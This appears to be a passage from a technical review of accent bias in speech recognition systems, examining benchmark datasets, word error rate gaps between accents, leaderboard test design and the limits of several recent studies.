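- OpenSLR83 has people reading aloud in six varieties of English from Britain and Ireland.
- ALLSSTAR consists of recordings of students at Northwestern University with 22 language backgrounds. The researchers used only the parts in which the students read.

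The researchers treated L2-Arctic's read and unscripted parts as two datasets and split ALLSSTAR into four by the text being read, which made eight datasets in all. In each dataset, they found the accent with the highest average WER across the systems and subtracted a standard accent's WER from that accent's WER. The standard accent was southern British English in OpenSLR83 and mainstream US English in the other datasets.

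The average gap over the 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English in OpenSLR83, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between a system's release date and its gap, where −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. The correlation was −0.75 for OpenSLR83 and −0.60 for the read part of L2-Arctic. They found no statistically significant decline in the gap on the other six datasets.

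The gaps remained large even in the two cases where they declined. The system that did best on Vietnamese speakers in L2-Arctic had a WER 10 points higher for them than for US speakers. In OpenSLR83, the gap shrank for several years, then widened with each of the latest systems. For the newest, Meta's Omnilingual from November 2025, the gap was 9.2 points, equal to the average for the whole period.

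The six other results are weaker evidence than they look. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about −0.5 to be significant, and a true correlation of −0.4 would miss that threshold about two times in three. The study therefore can't show whether the gap stayed the same or shrank slowly and unevenly. It does show that larger systems and more data had not made accent gaps negligible by 2025.

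### Mean degradation

The correlations don't show how much speakers lose when a newer system does worse than an older one. For this, Metzger and colleagues defined the mean degradation. They put the systems in order of release, compared every system with every earlier one and kept only the pairs in which the later system had the higher WER:

mean degradation = average of (later WER − earlier WER), over pairs where the later WER is higher

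Suppose four successive systems have WERs of 30%, 12%, 20% and 15% for some accent. The later system is worse in two of the six pairs, 12% to 20% and 12% to 15%, so the mean degradation is (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5 points. The measure excludes the other four pairs, so it can be high even when WER has fallen substantially overall, as it did here by half from the first system to the last.

| Dataset | Accent with the highest WER | Its mean degradation (points) | Standard accent's mean degradation (points) |
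|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, first list of short sentences | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, second list of short sentences | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

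The standard accent has the lower error rate in every row, and the difference is significant in all but the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. In the Speech Accent Archive, the two rates are almost equal because the first version of Whisper also did unusually badly on US speakers.

*The Little Prince* has the largest average gap, 26 points, but the smallest mean degradation in the third column. Vietnamese speakers probably had high error rates on it with most of the systems, so a new system could hardly raise them much further.

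The largest increase was for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, whose WER on the second list of short sentences rose by 65 points between Whisper Large v2 (December 2022) and Meta's MMS (May 2023). Between the same two systems, their WER rose by 45 points on the first list, and that of Korean speakers in the Speech Accent Archive rose by 18 points. WER rose much less for US speakers in each case. Some smaller increases involve newer systems. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, released in 2025, transcribed a Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", while Whisper Large v2 transcribed it correctly.

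### How far these comparisons can be trusted

MMS is a separate system from Whisper. Meta built it to cover more than a thousand languages and acknowledged that Whisper did better on some standard benchmarks. Someone who installed each new version of Whisper would not have experienced the 65-point loss. Every example of degradation that Metzger and colleagues give involves two different developers, such as OpenAI and Nvidia or Google and Meta.

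They defend these comparisons by saying that the field itself ranks systems by a single WER, however different their purposes, and that they wanted to describe the field as a whole. This is reasonable for showing that a newer system can't be assumed to be better for everyone. But the study doesn't compare versions of the same system, which would help users judge whether a product's next version is likely to make things worse. Nor does it compare the best system for each accent in each year, which would show whether the best available technology is closing the gap.

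Minority accents also have higher mean degradation partly because they start with more errors, which leaves more room for large swings. If another accent's WERs were a third of those in the example above, at 10%, 4%, 6.7% and 5%, its mean degradation would be 1.8 points instead of 5.5, even though both accents' WERs had risen and fallen in the same proportions. The extra errors are real for the people who speak with minority accents, but mean degradation alone doesn't show that recognition of their accents is less stable in relative terms.

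Choosing the worst accent after seeing the scores adds to this. A single terrible result raises an accent's average WER, which makes the accent more likely to be chosen, and also raises its mean degradation. The samples are also small. ALLSSTAR has 102 second-language speakers from 21 backgrounds, an average of fewer than five per background. With the 6-point standard deviation used earlier, the worst of 21 equally difficult groups would score about 5 points above the average by chance. Chance can't fully explain the gaps of 9 to 26 points, but some of them are probably overestimates.

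Most of the speech was read aloud, which tends to mask an accent, so in that respect the gaps may be underestimates. The one unscripted dataset is too small to help much. Its standard accent comes from a single recording of one of the researchers, because L2-Arctic had no unscripted speech by a native speaker, and its accented speech comes from at most four Korean speakers. The paper's figure of about 20 points for recent systems' gaps on unscripted speech therefore needs a much larger test before anyone relies on it.

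Four of the eight datasets also overlap, because they contain the same ALLSSTAR students. Only one of the systems, Google's Chirp 3, is a closed model. The newest system dates from November 2025, so the comparison leaves out Cohere's Transcribe, which led the leaderboard in March 2026. The Scottish results in AppTek's 2026 test of call-centre speech show that large differences between accents remained that year.

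### Benchmarks as regression tests

Metzger and colleagues explain the losses by analogy with regression testing in software engineering. After changing a program, engineers rerun tasks it already handled correctly to check that nothing has broken. Speech researchers use standard benchmarks in much the same way when their main aim is something other than accuracy in English. MMS's developers wanted to cover more languages, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio team wanted to handle more kinds of task, and Carnegie Mellon's OWSM team wanted to reproduce Whisper with public data. Each team also tested its system on standard English sets to check that it hadn't fallen too far behind.

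Testing on benchmark sets reveals losses only for the kinds of speech the sets contain. If a set includes US lecturers but no Nkore speakers, a team will notice a 3-point loss for the lecturers but could unknowingly release a system with a 65-point loss for the Nkore speakers.

The best evidence for this explanation is a ranking of all the accents by mean degradation, because it doesn't depend on picking out the worst one. US English had the lowest or second-lowest figure in six of the seven datasets where it was the standard, and the third-lowest of twelve in the other. In the ALLSSTAR datasets, it had the second-lowest of 21 or 22 accents. The OpenSLR83 result fits the explanation less well, because Southern British English, the prestige accent there, had the second-highest mean degradation, after Irish English. Since the benchmarks are mostly American, they may never have done much to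 prevent degradation for southern British speakers either.

Nobody has tested the explanation directly by comparing teams that check many accents with teams that don't. Such a comparison would need to account for training data, because accents that are rare in tests are often rare in training too, and that alone could cause large swings between systems. The audit's ten families are too few to separate the effects of testing and training data. MMS and Omnilingual, which had no multi-accent evaluations, are involved in several of the worst cases, but Canary-Qwen, which had three, also did worse than Whisper on some Nkore recordings.

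### Systems that have learned the test

Adding an accent to a public benchmark doesn't guarantee that scores on it will remain informative. One danger is contamination, where test recordings or their transcripts end up in a system's training data. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out on the leaderboard. They use several datasets partly so that a suspiciously good score on one will stand out, and they include some whose licences forbid commercial use, which should deter companies from training on them.

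A system can also learn the peculiarities of a benchmark without having seen the exact test recordings. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), of the voice AI company Hume AI, define benchmark optimisation in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* as a gain in reported performance that comes from features specific to the benchmark rather than from better transcription in general. They tested 11 open systems on VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech, looking for places where a system could not determine the reference transcript from the sound alone.

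Their first method uses mistakes in the reference transcripts. In one VoxPopuli recording, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference omits "Thank you". Six of the 11 systems omitted it too. The researchers then synthesised the same sentence in several voices. Five systems omitted "Thank you" when the voice imitated the original speaker, but only one did when it imitated a parliamentary speaker recorded in June 2026, after the systems had been trained. With a generic synthetic voice, all 11 included it. The systems could evidently recognise the words, and something about the voice or the recording led most of the six to drop them.

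To find such mistakes on a large scale, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, looked for words that four other systems all transcribed differently from the reference. They found 1,113 probable mistakes, affecting 40% of the VoxPopuli recordings and about 3% of the words. In a sample checked against human corrections, 93% of the probable mistakes were genuine. They report that the systems showing this behaviour reproduced the mistakes 18–30% of the time, and that the systems with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli did so most often.

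In another test, the researchers silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, some of the best-scoring systems still wrote the exact missing number in roughly 30–40% of cases. Context can explain some of these correct answers, but several systems did worse on new audiobook recordings from readers who had only recently begun. A third test used different spellings that sound identical, such as "Mr" in VoxPopuli's transcripts and "Mister" in LibriSpeech's. Some systems switched to match the dataset's spelling about 90% of the time.

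The effect on a score is small. If 3% of the reference words are wrong and a system reproduces 18–30% of those mistakes, it scores about 0.5 to 0.9 points better on VoxPopuli than a system that transcribes all of those words correctly. VoxPopuli is one of eight sets, so the system's leaderboard average improves by about 0.1 points, but in March 2026 only 0.05 points separated first place from second.

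The researchers did not compare accents, but their findings affect how far readers can trust a benchmark to represent an accent. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the leaderboard, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data. A low WER for such a speaker may reflect the system's prior exposure to that person's voice and to the way parliamentary staff wrote up their speeches, so it is weaker evidence of how well the system recognizes other people with the same accent. Adding noise to the old recordings doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Lebryk and colleagues found that several systems behaved the same way after noise was added.

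### The leaderboard's hidden recordings

To reduce the risk of developers tuning their systems to the benchmark, Hugging Face added recordings that they can't download. Its *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (May 2026) introduced about 30 hours of speech from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. ("Benchmaxxing" is slang for tuning a system to benchmarks.) The recordings are divided into 11 parts, or splits, and cover five accents: American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian. Developers submit a system, and the organisers run it on the recordings.

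The default ranking still uses only the public sets, but users can include the hidden scores and see how the order changes. The organisers left these scores out by default because both companies sell speech data to developers. Hugging Face asked them not to sell these particular recordings, but a customer may have trained on very similar ones. Using two suppliers reduces the advantage of buying from either.

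Hugging Face publishes the average WER for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and non-American accents. The American and non-American averages contain different mixtures of speech, according to the published list of splits, so the difference between them may not reflect accent alone.

| | Scripted splits | Conversational splits | Share conversational |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 2 | 3 | 60% |
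| Non-American | 4 | 2 | 33% |

Conversation is usually harder to transcribe, so the American average has the harder mixture. Suppose a system has a WER of 4% on scripted speech and 12% on conversation, whatever the accent. If every split counts equally, then

American: (2 × 4% + 3 × 12%) / 5 = 8.8%

Non-American: (4 × 4% + 2 × 12%) / 6 = 6.7%

The system appears to be 2.1 points better on non-American accents, although accent does not affect its accuracy. If its WER were 2 points higher on every non-American split, the averages would be 8.8% and 8.7%, and the gap would not show. The score, which Hugging Face introduced to "highlight gaps and biases", confounds accent with setting, as described earlier.

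The non-American average can also hide poor results on Indian English, since four of its six splits are Australian, Canadian or British.

Users can't check, because Hugging Face doesn't publish a score for each split. Its stated reason is that developers could use those scores to raise their results by concentrating on a particular accent or supplier. The concern is understandable, since a developer whose model did poorly on the Indian conversations could buy similar data from the same supplier. But a company choosing software for Indian callers needs the separate scores. Working on a weak accent is also usually good, and is a problem only when the improvement is limited to one supplier's recordings.

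A compromise would be to publish an average for each of the table's four cells. Users could then compare American and non-American accents within the same style of speech. Each cell has at least two splits, so the averages would not reveal any individual split's score. They would still not provide a score for Indian English.

### How new accents reach the leaderboard

Hugging Face has since added two accents. Bezzam (2026) announced them on 6 November in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, a post written with the company Liva AI. None of the five accents in the earlier hidden sets was African, and none came from Kachru's Expanding Circle, which includes Egypt.

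Adding accents to a test can make scores from different dates hard to compare. If a non-American average starts to include Egyptian and Nigerian recordings and its WER rises, the rise may come entirely from the new mix of accents. Finding out whether a gap has shrunk requires recalculating the older systems' scores on the same accents, as Metzger and colleagues did with their 16 systems.

Indian English has also gained a much larger test. In *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, Bezzam, Banga and colleagues introduced Monsoon, a group of test sets for Indian English and Hindi with 4,888 speakers in total. The sets are meant to reveal differences that an overall WER hides. Monsoon's public and hidden parts share no speakers, so a model trained on the public recordings won't have been trained on those of the people in the hidden part. Monsoon should also have enough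 speakers to compare groups within India. The two Indian splits from May were hardly large enough for that, at less than two and a half hours in total.

The choice of accents still depends heavily on who offers recordings. When Hugging Face announced the first hidden sets, Wei Chu, a researcher at the speech company Olewave, said that many good open datasets were being overlooked because their creators had no sales teams. Hugging Face replied that anyone can propose a dataset through the project's public code repository.

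*Position*, a 2026 paper on AI leaderboards and the Global South, lists existing benchmarks for India, Africa and the Arabic-speaking world that global leaderboards leave out, and blames their omission on governance. It argues that leaderboards have no independent oversight or rules on conflicts of interest, and that commercial pressure tends to correct their failures only when these affect paying customers in richer countries. Nvidia employees co-wrote the leaderboard's own paper, and Nvidia had 18 of the 86 ranked systems, which gives some grounds for concern about conflicts of interest, though outsiders can use the public evaluation scripts to check results on the public sets. The organisers added Monsoon and the African data voluntarily, but nothing obliges them to keep adding regional data or to give those accents any weight in the main average.

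WER also doesn't show whether the errors are in important details. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes the most recent addition, a set of 300 workplace recordings with 1,482 details that have to be exactly right, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper Large v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet v3 both had WERs of about 10%, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87% of the details and Parakeet's 79%. The announcement, published on 2 December, gives no results by accent.

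## Recordings made for the test, with the script or the scenario held fixed

Researchers can separate the effect of accent from those of vocabulary and setting by making new recordings in which every speaker has the same task. They can give all the speakers an identical script, or fix only the scenario, such as a call to a bank, and let people choose their own words. An identical script allows a cleaner comparison, because differences in vocabulary can't explain differences in errors. A fixed scenario controls vocabulary less but produces speech that is closer to real conversation.

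### The same answers from 98 people

The test speakers in CARB, the set of prompts and answers described earlier, all read the same script. Al-Ali and colleagues hired 138 adults from 54 countries through the freelancing site Upwork and divided the material into three parts. In the test part, 98 people each read all 222 answers. They had to read the text exactly, including its deliberate mistakes, and re-record any answer in which they skipped or replaced a word. The researchers didn't reject any recording because of its accent, even when the accent changed the meaning.

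Error rates rose with the strength of the accent, as rated by the three tutors. WER was about twice as high for heavily accented speakers as for native speakers, with ratios from 1.4 to 2.3 depending on the system. All eight systems did worst on speakers of Japanese, Sino-Tibetan and Niger-Congo languages, and consistently better on native English speakers and speakers of Austronesian languages (a family that includes Tagalog and Malay). Equipment could contribute to these differences, because people recorded themselves outside a studio. There were also only about two speakers per country, too few to break the results down by country.

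Another comparison in the paper is less well controlled. The systems did much better on the questions than on the answers (3% against 13% for Whisper Large v3). Al-Ali and colleagues attribute this to the answers' lack of context, but only three people read the test questions, so the difference also depends on who was speaking.

The tutors then judged whether the pronunciation in each of 402 recordings from two of the speakers was acceptable or needed correction. All three agreed on 68% of the recordings. They differed even on the simple phrase "in the ocean", where one tutor wanted a Japanese speaker's "ocean" corrected and the other two accepted it. All three asked for a correction in only 6% of cases, and in all of these the accent affected the meaning.

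Whisper made errors in about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors accepted. The figure was 48–68% for Nvidia's systems and 71–80% for two older wav2vec 2.0 systems. Al-Ali and colleagues conclude that pronunciation mistakes don't justify the higher error rates for accented speakers. They are probably right, but the claim is based on only two speakers. It also needs the same figure for native speakers, because many answers are single words, which the systems often get wrong whoever says them.

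Playing the question before the answer helped most with single words and with medium and heavy accents.

### How a different vowel becomes a wrong word

An unfamiliar vowel doesn't always lead to a wrong word. In parts of the American South, "fist" can sound like "feest", and "feast" like "faced". Suppose a Southern speaker says "fist", and the sound fits "feast" four times better than "fist", judging by the speakers in the system's training data. The odds of each word also depend on the context:

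odds of "feast" over "fist" = (how much better it fits the sound) × (how much likelier it is in that place)

If the word stands alone and both words are equally common, the odds are 4 × 1, or 4 to 1 for "feast", so the system writes the wrong word. After "he clenched his", "fist" might be a thousand times more likely than "feast". The odds are 4 × 1/1,000, or 250 to 1 against "feast", and the transcript is correct. Current systems don't calculate these odds separately, but the effect is similar. A shifted vowel therefore causes an error mainly when it makes the word resemble another plausible word. This may be why the questions in CARB were most useful for the stronger accents.

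For *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) recorded people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech research. They ran the recordings through DARLA (Dartmouth Linguistic Automation), a program that linguists use to transcribe speech and measure vowels. DARLA got more vowels wrong for the Tennesseans than for the Pennsylvanians. The researchers compared each misrecognized vowel with the one DARLA put in its place, and attributed 50.2% of its vowel errors for the Tennesseans to the Southern Vowel Shift.

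The shift is a set of linked changes in Southern vowels. *Advances in Completely Automated Vowel Analysis for Sociophonetics*, which also used DARLA, analysed recordings in which the vowels of "bait" and "bet" partly trade places, with signs of a weaker change in "beat" and "bit". Southerners also tend to pronounce the vowel of "ride" as one long sound instead of a glide between two. In southern Appalachia, people do this even before consonants such as p, t and k, as in "pipe" and "fight". The Linguistic Society of America's summary of a December 2026 webinar on the study lists this pronunciation among the sources of the errors.

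The 50.2% is a share of the Tennesseans' errors, not of the gap between the two groups. If DARLA got 30% of the Tennesseans' vowels wrong and 20% of the Pennsylvanians', for example, half of the Tennesseans' errors would be 15 percentage points, more than the whole 10-point gap. Pennsylvanians' vowels presumably produce some of the same confusions, so the shift's contribution to the gap depends on how much more common those confusions are with Tennesseans.

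DARLA is also far less accurate than current systems. An earlier paper on Appalachia, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), reported a WER of 59.5% for Southern speakers and 47.2% for Midland speakers, whose dialect region lies to the north. Neither of its two measures of rhythm predicted the errors. Speakers whose vowels were more distinct from each other tended to have fewer errors, at least in the Midland group, which again suggests that vowels matter.

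The DARLA studies are therefore better evidence of how errors arise than of how common they are today. According to the Linguistic Society's summary, a spot-check suggests that the vowel errors persist in a newer end-to-end system, though it can't show how often. The summary also describes a new, exploratory analysis of interviews with the speakers. Recognition errors for those who said they adjusted or suppressed their accent were still largely tied to the vowel shift, perhaps because people have little conscious control over these vowels. Testing that explanation would require comparing errors for the same people when they try to adjust their accent and when they don't.

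Scott and colleagues also found a link between vowels and error rates when they examined eleven features of pronunciation in Washington State. Error rates varied, for example, with whether speakers pronounced "cot" and "caught" with different vowels. In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023) found that one system's errors on L2 speakers were systematic and consistent across people with similar pronunciation. When errors are this consistent, a few speakers may be enough to discover which sounds cause trouble, even if they are too few to measure the size of an accent gap.

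Recordings of the same script can still differ, for example in reading speed. *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* found that speed affected the accuracy of Google's speech-to-text service. Slower speech did not consistently improve accuracy for speakers of marginalised varieties, although it did for other speakers. Telling people to slow down is therefore an unreliable way to reduce an accent gap.

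### Role-played calls in fourteen accents

A test can avoid the masking effect of reading by fixing the scenario instead of the script. Beck and colleagues, of the speech technology company AppTek, recorded 873 calls this way. In each call, one person played a call-centre agent and another a customer. The pair chose one of sixteen topics, such as banking, insurance or travel, agreed on a rough situation and improvised for 5 to 15 minutes. All the speakers used the same internet-calling platform on their own laptops, phones or tablets.

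The recordings contain 128.6 hours of speech from 156 people, with 10 to 16 speakers and roughly 8 to 11 hours for each of the fourteen accents. None of the audio or text was public before the release in April 2026, so the systems tested in the paper are unlikely to have trained on it, though future systems could, since anyone can now download it. Professional transcribers wrote the reference transcripts without automatic drafts. The researchers then used a recognition system to flag the 10% of segments most likely to contain mistakes, and reviewers found minor problems in about 40% of those.

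Beck and colleagues tested twelve open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. The most accurate on average was Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, whose WER ranged from 4.7% for Australian speakers to 11.1% for Scottish speakers. The least accurate was OpenAI's Whisper Large v2, whose WER ranged from 9.3% for Australian speakers to 33.0% for Indian speakers. The highest WER for any accent was 2.4 times the lowest with Qwen and 3.5 times the lowest with Whisper. Every accent had a lower WER with Qwen than with Whisper, but Scottish speakers still had a higher WER with Qwen than Australian speakers had with Whisper.

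These ratios come from the paper's table of results because the relative gaps quoted in its text seem to be wrong. The text gives 26% for Nvidia's Canary-1B and 48% for Parakeet v3, but the correct figures are 126% and 148%, which match the ratios of 2.3 and 2.5 given earlier.

The order of the accents is uncertain. A group of ten speakers has a margin of error of about 4 points either way under the assumptions used earlier, which is enough to rearrange much of the list. Australian English had the lowest WER with all twelve systems, ahead of General American, even though most of the standard test sets are American. British English had a higher average WER (11.7%) than Irish (9.4%) or Southern US English (8.8%). This may be due to something about the ten British speakers other than a lack of British speech in the systems' training data.

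An accent can also be hard for some systems and fairly easy for others. Indian English had the seventh-lowest WER of the fourteen accents with Microsoft's Phi-4 (9.4%) but the third-highest with IBM's Granite 8B (15.7%). The recordings were identical, so this difference must come from the systems, which is a good reason not to describe an accent as inherently difficult to recognize.

### A newer version that did worse on seven accents

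Beck and colleagues ran versions 2 and 3 of Whisper Large on the same calls, which allows a comparison between versions of one system that Metzger and colleagues did not make. The average WER fell from 16.0% to 15.0%, but results varied widely by accent.

| Accent | Whisper v2 | Whisper v3 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 33.0% | 11.9% | −21.1 |
| Canadian | 16.4% | 14.5% | −1.9 |
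| Southern US | 13.7% | 12.1% | −1.6 |
| Australian | 9.3% | 8.1% | −1.2 |
| General American | 11.0% | 9.9% | −1.1 |
| Scottish | 17.4% | 17.3% | −0.1 |
| Welsh | 16.6% | 16.6% | 0 |
| Irish | 12.8% | 13.0% | +0.2 |
| African American Vernacular | 14.6% | 15.3% | +0.7 |
| Chinese | 18.2% | 20.1% | +1.9 |
| Singaporean | 15.9% | 18.0% | +2.1 |
| British | 14.2% | 16.6% | +2.4 |
| South African | 16.2% | 19.1% | +2.9 |
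| Mexican | 14.3% | 18.4% | +4.1 |

The error rate rose for seven accents, fell for six and stayed the same for one. The average for the thirteen accents other than Indian English rose from 14.7% to 15.3%, so the improvement in the overall average comes entirely from Indian English. The rate for Mexican speakers rose by about 4 errors per hundred words.

The choice of speakers matters less here than in a comparison between accents, because both versions transcribed the same people, and someone who is hard to understand raises both scores. The changes of less than one point may still mean nothing, but five of the seven increases are about 2 points or more.

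The 33.0% WER for Indian English is so far above every other result that it may reflect a failure other than ordinary misrecognition. None of the other eleven systems exceeded 19% on the same speakers. The group has only thirteen speakers, so a few calls that failed badly could produce such a figure.

### The effect of cutting up the calls

The two versions of Whisper also depend heavily on segmentation, or cutting a long recording into pieces short enough for a system to process. Whisper accepts at most 30 seconds at a time. The accent results above use Silero, a free program that detects speech and cuts between stretches of it. Beck and colleagues also tried cutting by hand, cutting with AppTek's own program, and cutting at fixed intervals.

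| Method | Average length of a piece | Whisper v2 | Whisper v3 | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.9 seconds | 18.5% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| AppTek's program | 7.9 seconds | 26.9% | 18.9% | 8.0% |
| Silero | 16.5 seconds | 16.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Fixed intervals | 30 seconds | 48.4% | 42.9% | 7.8% |

The error rates are averages over the fourteen accents. Qwen's barely changes with how the recordings are cut, while Whisper v3's is four times as high with fixed intervals as with hand-cut pieces. The cutting method can also change which system does better. Whisper v3 has a slightly lower error rate than Kyutai's system on hand-cut pieces (10.7% against 11.1%) but a much higher one with Silero (15.0% against 11.3%).

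Silence may explain much of this. Each person has a separate track, which is quiet while the other person talks. The 873 calls lasted 10.4 minutes on average, so the tracks total about 303 hours, of which only 128.6 are speech. Cutting the tracks every 30 seconds leaves the silence in. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Whisper v3 often produced text for clips with no speech, and the same fault would add many wrong words to these calls. Fixed intervals also cut through words, but that can't be the main problem, because Qwen did well with them.

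Some of the seven accents that got worse may have improved when the calls were cut by hand. With hand-cut pieces, the average WER fell by 7.8 points from version 2 to version 3. Over fourteen accents, that is a total of 109 points, far more than Indian English alone could plausibly account for, so other accents must have improved too. The accent results are available only for Silero, so the losses can be attributed only to Whisper and Silero together. A company that used this combination would still have those losses, and most companies will use some automatic method, since cutting every call by hand is impractical.

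### What role-played calls leave out

People in a role-play have nothing at stake, whereas a real customer may be angry about a bill or worried about a cancelled flight. A real agent also repeats the same phrases all day and knows the product names. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not have known the technical terms of the industry they were discussing. The researchers also asked them to invent account details and avoid excessive swearing. Real calls could have higher or lower error rates, because agents' practised phrases might be easier to recognize and customers' agitated speech might be harder.

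The recordings are also quieter than many real calls. Participants made 78% of them in quiet homes, 19% in controlled indoor public spaces and 3% outdoors, and automatic checks measured background noise. The quiet conditions keep noise from interfering with the comparison of accents, but leave open whether an accent gap widens on a busy street.

Both speakers in a call also seem to come from the same accent group, since the paper assigns each call to one accent. In practice, an Indian agent often speaks to a British or American customer, and people adjust their speech to each other. A system's accuracy on Indian agents might therefore differ in real calls.

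The scenario is the same for all the accents, but the speakers differ in more than accent. All eleven Chinese speakers are between 18 and 30, while none of the ten Southern US speakers is under 30. Nine of the ten British speakers are women. Age or gender may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of accent. Ten people also can't represent the variation within a category such as "British".

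The paper does not report results by role, though every call has the agent and the customer on separate tracks. Comparing error rates between the tracks would show whether recognizers make more errors on customers' speech, which may consist of shorter replies, than on the speech of agents with the same accent.

### Conversations between friends and colleagues

Sanabria and colleagues gave their speakers even more freedom. For EdAcc, released in 2023, they paid pairs of friends or acquaintances to record video calls of 20 to 60 minutes, and offered prompts on topics such as hobbies. They chose friends because people speak more naturally with someone they know. The collection has almost 40 hours of conversation and covers more than 40 self-described accents and 51 first languages.

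The version of Whisper available at the time had a WER of 19.7% on EdAcc's test calls and 2.7% on the cleaner half of LibriSpeech. An unnamed commercial system had WERs of 18.7% and 3.8%. The difference is much too large for accent alone to explain. Unlike LibriSpeech, EdAcc also has spontaneous speech and overlapping voices on one track, and it was recorded on ordinary home equipment.

A comparison within EdAcc removes some of these differences. Both voices in a call were on one track, so the researchers could calculate only one WER per call. They therefore compared accents using calls in which both people spoke the same L1 variety. Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English had higher error rates than the others. Before their conversations, the speakers had all read the same short passage about a shopping trip from the Speech Accent Archive. Comparing each person's errors in the reading and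 the conversation could separate the effect of accent from that of conversation, but the paper gives results only for the conversations.

A scenario can also fix the subject matter. For *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded 3.9 hours of people summarising research papers on language technology and answering questions about them. The smallest Whisper model made errors that show how accent and technical vocabulary can combine. It transcribed "low resource language" as "only source language" and "n grams" (sequences of n words) as "enzymes". Each wrong transcription sounds fairly similar to the right one and uses more common words.

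Overall, the model got technical terms wrong in 35 of 117 cases (30%) and grammatical words such as "the" in 62 of 966 (6%). The paper reports a sixfold difference, 45.8% against 7.6%, because it averages the error rates of individual words and so gives a word that occurs once as much weight as one that occurs ten times. If every occurrence counts equally, the difference is just under fivefold.

PAREDA has only one speaker for each of its three accents, so it can't be used to measure differences in accuracy between accents. OpenAI's commercial Whisper service had a word error rate of 9.6% on the Indian speaker, a lecturer, and 18.2% on the Australian speaker, a student. The difference could be due to their experience, voices or microphones just as easily as their accents.

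Its comparison of systems has a different flaw. Jin and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper against reference transcripts that it had drafted and they had corrected by hand. It clearly beat the other systems, with WERs of 4–5%. An editor correcting a plausible draft will tend to leave doubtful words as they are, and the system that wrote the draft is then scored as correct on those words. A second editor's versions of ten transcripts differed from the first editor's by only 2.8%, but their agreement is weak evidence if they both corrected the same draft. Beck and colleagues avoided the problem by having people transcribe from scratch.

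### African accents in several kinds of use

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* covers African-accented English in several uses. Researchers at the company Intron Health combined seven collections of recordings, with 108 accents from 11 countries, and tested 19 systems. The collections don't share a script or a scenario. The table gives WERs for two widely used open systems and for Sahara V2, Intron's own system.

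| Material | Whisper v3 | Canary-Qwen | Sahara V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read medical and general text | 26.5% | 29.9% | 11.8% |
| Conversations, medical and other | 13.5% | 96.6% | 12.0% |
| Parliamentary debates | 20.0% | 18.2% | 13.0% |
| Simulated Nigerian medical consultations | 31.8% | 97.9% | 18.1% |
| Read names, numbers and commands | 43.2% | 42.9% | 11.7% |
| Call-centre recordings | 24.7% | 39.1% | 13.5% |

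Whisper and Canary-Qwen did much worse on African speech than on LibriSpeech, where both have WERs of about 2% or less. Whisper did twice as well on conversations as on read text, the reverse of the usual pattern, probably because the read text includes many clinical terms. African names were hardest, with a WER of 73% for Whisper and 12% for Sahara.

Accent probably doesn't explain Canary-Qwen's WERs of almost 100%. The two collections where they occurred consist of long recordings, which the researchers ran without cutting them up. The same system had an average WER of 10% or lower on Beck and colleagues' calls, which were in pieces of a minute or less. The researchers suggest that large systems built around language models are worse at conversation, but they would first need to rule out file length as the cause.

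Sahara's lead is plausible because Intron trained it on varied African English. But Intron also released several of the collections in the test, so Sahara could have an advantage on them without being equally good on other African speech. The paper also has errors. Sahara V2's WERs for Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and South Africa are identical, in the same order, to its results in the last five rows of the table above, so somebody seems to have copied the wrong numbers into the list of countries.

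The country results for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe show how the effect of a recording setting can look like the effect of an accent. Its WER was 40% for Nigeria and 58–60% for Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, but only 15–22% for Uganda, Rwanda and North Africa. Only the first four countries have parliamentary recordings, on which the system had a WER of 64%. On medical and general text read aloud, its WER was 25%, slightly better than Whisper's. The parliamentary recordings, rather than the accents, are therefore the most likely reason for the difference between countries.

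## Recordings collected from the internet: podcasts, vlogs and business calls

Tests based on scripts and role-plays don't measure how well a system transcribes people who are talking for their own reasons. Podcasts, vlogs and companies' conference calls contain plenty of such speech. Researchers call these recordings found audio, because they were made for another purpose and only later collected for testing. They are cheap and realistic, but the researcher usually can't ask the speakers where they grew up or keep the topic, microphone and room constant.

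### How researchers turn online videos into a test

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection process in some detail. The test, released in June 2026, has 690 hours of speech in several languages and dialects, mostly from YouTube. It includes ten hours of English in each of six accents: Chinese, Filipino, Indian, Japanese, Scottish and Singaporean.

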